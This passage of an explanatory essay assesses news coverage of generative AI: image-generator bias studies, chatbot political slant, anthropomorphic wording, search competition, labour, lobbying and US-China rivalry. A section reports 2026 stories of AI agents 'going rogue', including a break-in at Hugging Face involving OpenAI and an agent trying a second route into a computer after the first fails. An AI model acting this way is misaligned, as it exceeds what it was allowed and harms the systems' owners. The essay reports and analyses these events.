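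OpenAI announced a fix that July. Users soon worked out part of it by asking for a picture of someone holding a sign, without saying what the sign should say. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", because OpenAI had been adding such words to prompts without users seeing them. The AI Incident Database lists New Scientist's report on the discovery. The extra words changed the pictures without changing what the model had learned. In *No quick fix*, a news report that America's Black Holocaust Museum republished, the computer scientist Kai-Wei Chang said that this was "not just a technical problem" and that AI would reflect society's biases as long as society had them.

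Anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it as often as they liked, which made more thorough tests possible. The largest test by a news organization was Bloomberg's in June 2023, which FlowingData's *Generative AI exaggerates stereotypes* (2023) credits to Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass. For *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), they generated 5,100 images, 300 for each of 17 prompts. Seven prompts named well-paid jobs, seven named badly paid jobs, and three concerned crime.

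A program averaged the skin colour in each face and matched it to one of six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The journalists counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. A team of reporters looked at every image and recorded whether the person seemed to be a man or a woman. They did not use software to guess gender because it often mistakes women of colour for men.

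In an analysis of images generated by Stable Diffusion, men outnumbered women by almost three to one, and lighter-skinned men were the majority in every well-paid job. The table compares some of the results with figures for American workers, including several from *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*, a summary of the analysis.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion's images | Actual US workers |
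|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3% women | 34% women |
| Doctor | 7% women | 39% women |
| Engineer | 1 woman in 300 images | 14% women |
| Fast-food worker | 70% darker skin | 70% white |
| Social worker | 68% darker skin | 65% white |

The results for gender are very strong. With 300 images per job, chance can't explain a gap between 3 and 34 per cent, and the reporters would have had to misjudge images repeatedly to produce it. Women were also overrepresented in four jobs, all in the low-paid group.

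The comparison for skin colour is weaker, as Bloomberg acknowledged, because skin tone isn't race. American labour statistics treat Hispanic origin separately from race, so the "white" category includes many Hispanic workers whom the Fitzpatrick scale might class as darker. Dim lighting in a picture also darkens the average colour of a face. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap in fast-food work, but they make its size uncertain. More than 80 per cent of the images of chief executives and lawyers showed lighter-skinned people, which was close to the real figures.

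One of Bloomberg's comparisons doesn't work. Stable Diffusion produced five darker-skinned inmates for every lighter-skinned one, and Bloomberg suggested that this might reflect states imprisoning Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of white Americans. But that rate is per person, and white Americans far outnumber Black Americans, so it would put roughly similar numbers of each in prison. The article's more direct comparison is better. More than 80 per cent of the generated inmates had darker skin, while people of colour make up less than half of federal prisoners.

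*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), a larger study published three months before Bloomberg's, analysed over 96,000 images from DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of the four researchers. They generated one set of images from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and another from prompts that named only a job. They then measured which images in the first set were most similar to those in the second. Unlike Bloomberg's reporters, they refused to decide the gender of each person in the pictures, arguing that an invented person has no gender or ethnicity to find out.

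The generated images of workers broadly followed American labour statistics, but all three systems underrepresented marginalized groups to varying degrees. This result is more moderate than Bloomberg's headline, but the two are compatible. A generator can show more women as housekeepers than as judges, as in real life, and still show far too few women as judges. Bloomberg chose jobs from the two ends of the pay scale, where stereotypes are likely to be strongest.

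Journalists simplified this study when they reported it. Its method avoids assigning people to groups, but MIT Technology Review's article, as *See how biased AI image models are* summarizes it, reported that DALL-E 2 produced white men 97 per cent of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director". A count like this is much easier to print, but it applies to one system and a few positions of authority.

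In November 2023, the Washington Post ran its own demonstration of bias in AI image generators, with Tiku among the reporters. According to FlowingData's *Demonstration of bias in AI generated images* (2023), its main point was that generators reproduce what is most common in their source pictures, not in the world. When the Post asked for a person receiving social services, for example, the pictures mostly showed people with dark skin, although most Americans who receive food stamps are white. Later that month, Stanford HAI's *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reported that stereotypes appeared even when a prompt didn't mention any group.

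The journalists behind these stories produced the evidence themselves, published their method and asked the company to respond. This made them much less dependent than most AI reporters on which sources they could reach. In its reply to Bloomberg, Stability AI didn't dispute the findings and said that all AI models reflect the biases of their training data.

### "Woke" chatbots and a second meaning of bias

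Conservatives complained about a different kind of bias. In December 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that it was dangerous to train AI to be "woke", a term that critics use for left-wing views on race and gender. The next month National Review, a conservative American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had refused to write a story about why drag queens reading to children was harmful, but would write one about why it was good. In another widely shared example, ChatGPT wrote a flattering poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump.

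These examples had the same weakness as Lemoine's evidence. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a screenshot proves that an answer is possible but not that it is typical. The two poems were still a fair test in principle, because the requests differed only in the politician's name.

Researchers soon tested chatbots more systematically. David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political questionnaires for *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), and 14 of them placed its answers on the left. For *More Human than Human* (2023), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues had ChatGPT answer a questionnaire many times as itself and then as a typical supporter of each party. Its own answers were closer to those it gave as a Democrat in the United States, a Labour supporter in Britain and a supporter of President Lula in Brazil.

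Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who had listed faults in AI journalism, objected that this second study had used an older model and an artificial way of asking questions. When they put the same questions to GPT-4 directly, it usually declined to give an opinion. Questionnaires force a chatbot to choose among fixed answers, but most people use it for tasks such as writing emails. The tests therefore supported the claim that the models leaned left when pressed for a view, but not the claim that ordinary users were receiving political messages.

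By early 2023, "bias" could mean either a skew in how AI treated groups of people or a political slant. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2023 that ChatGPT had "shortcomings around bias", Gebru's supporters and Musk's could both agree with him while thinking of different problems. This ambiguity helps explain why Allaham and colleagues found more reports of discrimination by AI in right-wing American outlets than in left-wing ones.

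Reducing one kind of bias can add to the other. Google tried to correct the skew that Bloomberg had measured by training its chatbot Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, so that a request for a doctor wouldn't always produce a white man. In February 2024 users found that Gemini also drew America's founding fathers and German soldiers of the Second World War as people of colour, and this became conservatives' best-known example of a woke AI. Google said it had failed to allow for cases where a range of people made no sense, and it stopped Gemini from drawing people for several months.

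Tests from 2025 and 2026 still find stereotypes, though developers can change them. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) compared plain requests for pictures of people in five occupations with requests that also asked for diversity. With the added wording, some generators produced a realistic mix of people, others hardly changed, and some overcorrected until nearly everyone belonged to the same group, much as Gemini had. Researchers were still developing tests for stereotyped defaults in September 2026, when *IMPLICIT-Bench* appeared.

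Political slant hasn't disappeared either. In a 2025 study, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 language models answered 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers asked the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. The study measured how the answers seemed to readers, not whether they were unfair, but partisan suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the results because both parties agreed.

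OpenAI reported in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT's answers are biased when someone asks about abortion or immigration.

### How often newspapers wrote that AI "thinks"

Gebru and Mitchell had blamed the press as well as companies for making software seem human. Ryazanov and colleagues searched their newspaper collection for sentences in which AI filled a role that normally belongs to a person, such as someone who thinks, knows, asks or speaks. They found 190 from before ChatGPT's launch and 1,011 from after it, so general news readers would have met such wording about five times as often. As a share of all sentences about AI, however, it fell from 3.22 to 2.33 per cent.

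About two-thirds of the fall came from a single cliché. In the summer and autumn of 2022, websites used image generators to age celebrities and published the results with lines such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". Two readers counted 42 and 48 such sentences among the 190 earlier ones, but only 11 and 17 in a sample of 200 later ones. Without the cliché, the share would have fallen from about 2.5 to about 2.2 per cent. Newspapers had mostly stopped publishing this type of story rather than become much more careful.

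Wording that presents a chatbot as a speaker, such as "the AI said" or "we asked AI", became more common instead. It is hard to avoid when the news is a conversation, like the one with Bing's chatbot that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published in February 2023. Writers also claim less with "the AI said" than with "AI thinks", because people use "says" for things without minds, such as parking signs.

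These numbers are approximate. The search missed human names, and pronouns such as "he" and "she", while catching technical terms such as "machine learning". The two readers also disagreed about how human-like many sentences were, putting only 65 per cent of the earlier sentences and 59.5 per cent of the later ones in the same category. The computer scientist tended to see ordinary technical language where the social scientist saw a machine described as having a mind. Newspaper readers may well differ in the same way.

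### Whether AI can "go rogue"

Journalists were still arguing about such language in 2026. That year newspapers reported a series of failures by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and often wrote that the agents had "gone rogue". One was a break-in at Hugging Face that involved OpenAI. In September the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

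In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli argued that human-like wording such as "go rogue" hides the flaws that people built into a system and lets companies avoid responsibility for them. Journalists who use it also borrow the companies' own language. Gebru and Mitchell made a similar complaint about LaMDA in 2022. Navaroli calls the break-in "OpenAI's hack", which makes the company, not the software, the subject of the story.

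The phrase "OpenAI's hack" can also mislead, because it could suggest that the company's staff decided to attack Hugging Face. "Rogue" at least conveys that a system did something outside its instructions. The word needn't imply feelings, since people also speak of rogue waves. A philosophical argument also supports such language. Daniel Dennett held that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is often the best way to predict what it will do, whatever is happening inside it. That approach is useful with an agent that tries a second route into a computer after the first one fails.

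Navaroli's own comparison shows how hard such language is to avoid. She likens the agents to a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password, and says nobody would call the child rogue or superintelligent, only good at spotting patterns and highly motivated. But comparing the agents to a motivated child implies that they want something, which the Associated Press says AI systems don't.

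There is little evidence on how much harm the wording does. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an experiment by Inie and colleagues (2024), who found that human-like descriptions don't necessarily make people trust a technology more. That weakens the common objection that such descriptions increase trust, but Navaroli's argument is mainly about blame. To test it, researchers could show people two reports of the same break-in, one about a rogue agent and one about a company whose software broke in, and ask whom they blamed.

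Reporters can meet most of both sides' concerns with a longer sentence. If the reporter had confirmed the facts, "An agent built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, which nobody had told it to do" would name the developer and make clear that the action was unplanned.

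## Claims that generative AI would shift the balance of power

Newspapers in 2022 and 2023 published many predictions that generative AI would shift power, but the writers disagreed about who would gain it and at whose expense. Business reporters expected Microsoft to take customers from Google. Regulators feared that the largest technology companies would become even harder to challenge. Others wrote about the balance of power between studios and screenwriters, lobbyists and voters, or the United States and China. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because one can come true while another fails. If a start-up's chatbot had ruined Google, for example, the regulators' fear would have seemed much less justified.

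### Google and Microsoft

Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google’s Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported in The New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red", which the article likened to pulling the fire alarm. An executive told the Times that Google's response would make or break the company, according to *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later told a Times podcast that he had never declared a code red and had only asked teams to move with urgency, according to *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* (Kahn, 2023). Both accounts could be true, since the original report referred to "management", but other publications soon attributed the code red to Pichai himself.

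*Is Google's 20-year dominance of search in peril?*, published in The Economist in February 2023, explained why a chatbot might hurt a search engine. Google shows advertisements beside a list of links and usually charges the advertiser when someone clicks. A chatbot gives one answer, which leaves less room for advertisements. An analyst at Morgan Stanley estimated that each ChatGPT answer cost about two cents, roughly seven times as much as a Google search. Microsoft had far less to lose than Google, because Bing had only 5 per cent of the American market for search advertising. Microsoft expected each percentage point of search that it gained to bring in another $2 billion a year.

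The same article gave good reasons to doubt that Google would fall. Google was the default search engine on more than 95 per cent of American smartphones, and it paid Apple about $15 billion a year to keep that position on Apple's devices. Chatbots were also best at questions such as "what is the capital of Spain?", which advertisers hardly cared about. About 80 per cent of Google's results pages had no lucrative advertisements at the top, so Google could lose many searches without losing much money.

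Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Google's publicity included an answer from Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. The Wall Street Journal suggested that Bard's error might be the most expensive wrong answer ever given in a science quiz, according to *Search wars*, The Week's round-up of the coverage.

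Bard's mistake probably explains only part of the fall in Alphabet's shares. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, reported for Reuters that a Google event had also failed to impress, which added to worries that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's new Bing had also made errors in its demonstration, but reporters didn't notice them until about a week later. Alphabet's shares had more than recovered by May, when Google showed AI features in most of its products. The $100 billion loss therefore reflected investors' nervousness that week and was a poor guide to Google's prospects.

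Some of the articles were more sceptical than their headlines. In the Guardian newsletter *Google and Microsoft are in an AI arms race* (Stokel-Walker, 2023), Chris Stokel-Walker wrote that he had used the new Bing for about a week and "didn't really see the point". Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told him it was "just wrong" to think of chatbots as a new form of search. A Wall Street Journal columnist found Bing's answers very good, but checked them on Google. Other writers hoped Google would have to compete for its customers. The editorial board of India's Business Standard concluded in *Challenging Google* that competition for an established leader is usually a good thing.

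Academics were divided too. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Will Generative AI Create a New Era of Search Competition?*, 60 per cent of a panel of business scholars agreed that generative AI would restore competition in search, and 30 per cent disagreed. One of the doubters, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School, expected an "incremental" effect at best, because people do much of their searching on phones, where long explanations are less useful.

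Greenstein was right about Bing. The table shows each search engine's yearly average share of searches, from MPGOne's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)*. A marketing agency calculated the averages from measurements by the research firm StatCounter.

| Year | Google, worldwide | Bing, worldwide | Google, US | Bing, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 92.1% | 3.2% | 87.2% | 6.9% |
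| 2023 | 92.4% | 3.0% | 88.6% | 6.6% |
| 2024 | 90.7% | 3.8% | 87.7% | 7.4% |
| 2025 | 89.9% | 4.0% | 86.1% | 8.0% |
| January–September 2026 | 90.4% | 4.9% | 85.4% | 9.5% |

In the year Microsoft launched its challenge to Google, Google's search share rose and Bing's fell. Bing's share has since grown by less than two percentage points worldwide.

These figures leave out chatbots, Google's more serious rival, because StatCounter doesn't count the questions people ask them. An OpenAI manager said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, points out that the manager didn't give a figure for Google or say which period or region the comparison covered. Two firms that analyse search traffic put the proportion at 12 and 7.5 per cent. If Google has 90 per cent of conventional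 searches, adding ChatGPT's to the total would reduce its share to about 76 per cent by OpenAI's estimate, or to between 81 and 84 per cent by the two firms' estimates. That is a larger loss than the table shows, but Google would still have most of the market.

Google's search revenue has also grown. It was more than $160 billion in all of 2022 and $63.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Year-on-year growth slowed during 2026, from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 17 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third.

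Part of the slowdown came from Google's own chatbot. More than a billion people use AI Mode, the version built into its search engine (Battelle, 2026, *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*). Google said in October that it earns less from a query there than from an ordinary search, and Alphabet's shares fell about 13 per cent the next day, compared with nearly 8 per cent after Bard's mistake. The Financial Times had warned in February 2023 that AI would threaten Google's high profit margins. That warning looks more accurate now than it did over the previous three years, though the pressure comes more from ChatGPT and Google's response to it than from Bing.

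By September 2026, Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a new model in its most capable range. It then returned to the top three laboratories, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A month later, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google's next model first. By 18 November, Google's best model was third, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Microsoft had no model in the top three.

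The belief that chatbots threatened Google also helped the company in court. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the American government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, partly because generative AI had brought new competitors into the market, but he forbade exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data.

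### The largest companies and everyone else

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, argued that AI could make companies like Google harder to displace, while business reporters were asking whether it would bring Google down. In *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, a guest essay in The New York Times on 3 May 2023, she wrote that a few powerful businesses controlled what developers needed to build AI: large stores of data, and computing power, which most developers rent from big companies' data centres. Such a business could refuse to supply a start-up that competed with it, or supply it on worse terms.

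Khan's evidence was mainly an analogy with the mid-2000s, when new internet companies offered free services that people welcomed. Some of those companies, she recalled, later gained enormous power and made money by tracking their users. She thought regulators had acted too late and shouldn't repeat the mistake. Her analogy shows that an open market can close, but it doesn't establish that the market for generative AI would.

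The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of technology companies, had made a longer case a month earlier in *Confronting Tech Power*. It described the same advantages in data and computing power, and added that companies could resist regulation by presenting themselves as national assets in a contest with China. The institute's leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, had advised Khan at the commission, so reporters who quoted both her and the institute weren't getting two independent opinions.

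An objection appeared the day after Khan's essay, when the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google researcher under the title *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*. The researcher argued that Google had no moat, meaning an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, because volunteers were already improving a language model from Meta on cheap equipment. Developers of such "open-weight" models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model.

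The researcher was partly right. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1,678 on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,609. Moonshot released the model's weights soon afterwards. Carbon led on several other tests, so the result doesn't show that the two models were equal. But it does suggest that a company can build a good model without Google's data and data centres.

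The success of OpenAI and Anthropic also counts against Khan's prediction. Neither was among the largest technology companies in 2022, but Google and Microsoft didn't manage to keep them out of the market, and by November 2026 both were ahead of Google in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

OpenAI and Anthropic both needed large companies' help, as Khan had expected. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by mid-2023, and Google and Amazon both invested in Anthropic. The commission's staff reported in January 2025, as Khan's term was ending, that such agreements could require a start-up to spend much of the money on its investor's computing services. The investors therefore profited from their rivals' success and learned a good deal about those rivals' businesses.

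Computing power has also become far more expensive. In early 2023 The Economist cited an estimate by Britain's competition authority that building a rival to Google's search engine from scratch would cost between $10 billion and $30 billion. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Khan was right that the need for computing power would limit who could compete at the top, but she underestimated how quickly new companies could join the incumbents. Most people have no more influence over five or six large AI companies than they had over three or four, so the new companies only partly resolve her concern.

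### Employers and workers

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. Pay was the main issue, but AI attracted much of the attention. The columnist Clarence Page wrote in the Observer-Reporter's *Against AI, political punditry can still do the write thing* that the guild had asked the studios not to replace writers with AI. The studios had offered only "annual meetings to discuss advancements in technology". Page wondered whether the strike was the start of a new movement like that of the Luddites, the English workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century, and whether columnists would be next.

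To find out whether ChatGPT could do his job, Page asked it if he should trust Donald Trump. It replied that it had no personal opinions and advised him to consider several perspectives. Page thought most readers would dismiss such an answer from a columnist as "wishy-washy". This was a fair test of whether the chatbot could do his job that week, but it showed little about whether it ever could. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid taking sides on politicians, so its caution was weak evidence of how well it could write.

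AI could also reduce writers' pay without replacing any of them. A studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft and then hire a writer to fix it. Under the guild's rules, the writer would earn less for the rewrite than for an original script, despite doing most of the work, and might have to share the credit, which affects later payments. The guild's proposals addressed this problem, so comparing the writers to Luddites was misleading. The writers wanted to control how studios used the software, and many were willing to use it themselves.

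The studios had their own reason to keep people involved. The US Copyright Office had confirmed in March 2023 that copyright does not protect material that a machine produced without human authorship. A studio that made a film from a chatbot's unedited script might have been unable to stop others from copying it.

After 148 days on strike, the guild won these terms:

- A studio can't count AI-generated text as a writer's work, or as source material that lowers a writer's pay or credit.
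- A studio can't require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- The guild keeps the right to argue that studios may not train AI on its members' scripts.

The terms protect writers whom a studio has hired, but they don't oblige a studio to hire anyone. The guild counted 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than the season before. The drop followed the strike and the studios' decision to make fewer series, so it isn't evidence that AI replaced writers. The contract also ran only until May 2026, so the guild has to defend its protections every few years.

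Illustrators had no comparable union. In September 2022 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose reported that Jason Allen had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture made by the image generator Midjourney. "Art is dead, dude," Allen told him. Artists complained that companies had trained image generators on their work without asking or paying them. Three illustrators sued Midjourney, Stability AI and the art website DeviantArt in January 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims proceed in August 2024.

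Book authors have won more money, though not over their main complaint, the use of their books to train AI. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over the pirated books. The screenwriters won less money over AI but, unlike the illustrators and authors, they gained a say in how their employers use it.

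### Organised interests and voters

In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, a guest essay in The New York Times on 15 January 2023, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that AI would help organised interests influence lawmakers. The evidence for some steps in their argument is much better than for others.

The claims began with ChatGPT's existing ability to write large numbers of letters to newspapers, comments on proposed regulations and messages to politicians. Researchers had shown that weaker models could do this. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and people who later tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance. Weiss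 told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

Lawmakers couldn't reliably spot such messages either. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, emailed about 7,200 state legislators about six issues, with some emails written by students and some by GPT-3. On three issues, the legislators answered both kinds equally often. On the other three, they answered the machine-written emails less often, by about four percentage points, for an average gap of about two points across all six. The experiment didn't test whether the emails changed legislators' votes.

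Campaigners also didn't need AI to flood a public consultation. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on whether internet providers should have to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted more than seven million of them using simple software. Generative AI does make fake comments more varied and so harder to detect.

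Sanders and Schneier were more worried about targeting. They imagined a system that would analyze public records of votes, donations and committee memberships to find the lawmakers with the most influence over a bill, then work out which groups those lawmakers listen to. For a tax bill, it might pick an undecided member of the right committee, identify a charity she trusts and calculate how large a donation would win the charity's support. A chatbot would write a message tailored to each person, and human lobbyists could deliver some of the messages.

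They gave no example of a working system but argued that one was likely because the data were public and the rewards high. Experienced lobbyists are scarce and expensive, while software could follow every bill in Congress and all the state legislatures at once.

This last step depends on lobbyists being valuable mainly for their expertise, but much of what clients pay for is access. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in 2012 that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. They still knew as much about politics, but they had lost a powerful contact. A chatbot has no such contacts, although it can help the people who do.

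Sanders and Schneier also recognized that cheap lobbying advice might help people who can't afford a lobbyist, but they expected wealthy organizations to benefit more because they could combine the advice with money and contacts.

The AI industry itself has since made one of the clearest uses of political power, through the old method of campaign spending. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. It is harder to know whether anyone has built the system that Sanders and Schneier described because, as they pointed out, people could follow a machine's lobbying plan without outsiders noticing. AI has made writing easy to produce, as they warned, but there is still little evidence that automated targeting has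 changed what legislators do.

### The United States and China

Newspapers often described AI as a race between the United States and China. In *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, a New York Times column from February 2023, Li Yuan attributed China's apparent lag to censorship, the government's tight control over private companies and worsening relations with the United States. Chatbots are especially hard to censor because their developers can't check every answer before users see it.

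The United States could influence the contest by restricting sales of computer chips. Companies train large models on thousands of specialized chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the American government banned the sale of the most powerful ones to China. The New York Times Magazine described the policy in July 2023 as a "silicon blockade". The government reasoned that having fewer chips would weaken China's AI and so limit its armed forces.

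Early evidence seemed to show that China was behind, but Baidu's share price was weak evidence about a whole country. The search company's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent in March 2023, when it presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, using recorded demonstrations. Alphabet's shares had fallen in a similar way after Google presented Bard a month earlier, and investors had been too pessimistic then.

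Critics objected to calling AI development a race, because a race has a finishing line and one winner, while two countries can both benefit from better medicine and both suffer if criminals misuse a model. The comparison also favours going faster over other remedies. Opponents of the proposed six-month pause, for example, argued that it would let China catch up. The AI Now Institute noted that this argument suited American companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

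China has come much closer to the United States in AI than many articles suggested in early 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Moonshot's Kimi outscored one of Google's best models on office work in 2026. Still, American companies held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' general ranking that November.

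It is unclear from this record whether the chip controls worked. They may have failed to stop Chinese companies from catching up, or they may have kept those companies from overtaking the Americans. The controls also didn't stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

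The two governments were also negotiating. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. A reader who knows only the story of a race would not expect countries to negotiate over weapons while competing over chips.

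### Human reason and machines

The broadest claim about power appeared in The Wall Street Journal on 24 February 2023. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and MIT computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher compared generative AI to the printing press, but thought it would have the opposite effect. Printing spread human ideas that readers could follow and dispute, while a language model condenses an enormous amount of writing into answers that nobody can trace to their sources.

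They therefore predicted a gap between knowledge and understanding. Since the Enlightenment of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, scientists have gained authority by showing how they reached their results. AI can produce a useful result without an explanation that people can check. If its answers are usually right, people may begin to accept them on trust, and machines would gain some of the authority that human reason has had. The three men wanted schools and professions to teach people to question AI.

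They relied mostly on historical comparisons and on the fact that chatbots often gave confident answers without reliable sources. Schmidt, a technology investor, also had a stake in the subject. A sceptic could reply that people already depend on things they don't understand. Few patients can explain how an anaesthetic works, but they haven't given up their own reason by accepting one, because they trust doctors, trials and regulators to check it.

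The essay's prediction that power would pass from reason to machines is harder to test than the others, because the essay set no date and it isn't clear what would count as such a shift. For the other predictions, researchers can follow Google's share of searches, read the terms of a writers' contract or compare Chinese and American models on the same test.

If doctors in a hospital accept 95 of every 100 recommendations from an AI system, they may have stopped thinking for themselves, or they may have checked each recommendation and found 95 good ones. Researchers could tell the difference by planting mistakes and counting how many the doctors caught. The result would cover only one task in one hospital, and Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were making a much broader claim.

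Surveys have a similar limit. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people about tasks they did with generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits the prediction, but people are poor judges of how hard they think, and someone might sensibly put less effort into checking a tool that works.

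Better measurements would still not show who had gained the power. When people accept a chatbot's answer without checking it, the company that trained the chatbot gains influence over what they believe. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher partly recognized this, since they expected the high cost of computing to limit the best machines to a few owners. To that extent, their claim is a version of Khan's, and researchers can test it by finding out who owns the systems and who decides how they answer.

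## Warnings of human extinction, and whether they distracted from other harms

The gravest prediction about power was that people would lose all of it to machines and might not survive. British newspapers had been printing this warning for years before ChatGPT. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched them for the phrase "existential risk" alongside AI and found about 200 items, the earliest from 2007. The coverage centred on a few men. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared from the start, the astronomer Martin Rees from 2012, when he helped to found a centre at Cambridge for studying such risks, and Elon Musk from 2015. The search missed articles that used other words, such as "extinction", so the theme probably appeared in more articles than it found.

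Within nine weeks in spring 2023, an open letter, an interview and a one-sentence statement turned this occasional subject into a running news story.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and released a week later, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if they wouldn't. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival, made its case by asking whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and untruth, whether they should automate all the jobs, whether they should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilization.

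The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and half of its questions are about propaganda and work. The institute also asked for watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. But on the day the letter was released, a Daily Mail headline asked whether AI could destroy humanity. The headline in Fortune (2023) began with Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and called the pause a "ban".

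Later stories looked at who had signed the letter. Some of the signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying new signatures. Its largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, so readers had some reason to wonder whether he wanted to slow down a competitor.

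### Signatories who did not expect an apocalypse

Many of the other signatories received almost no attention. For *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received answers from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about.

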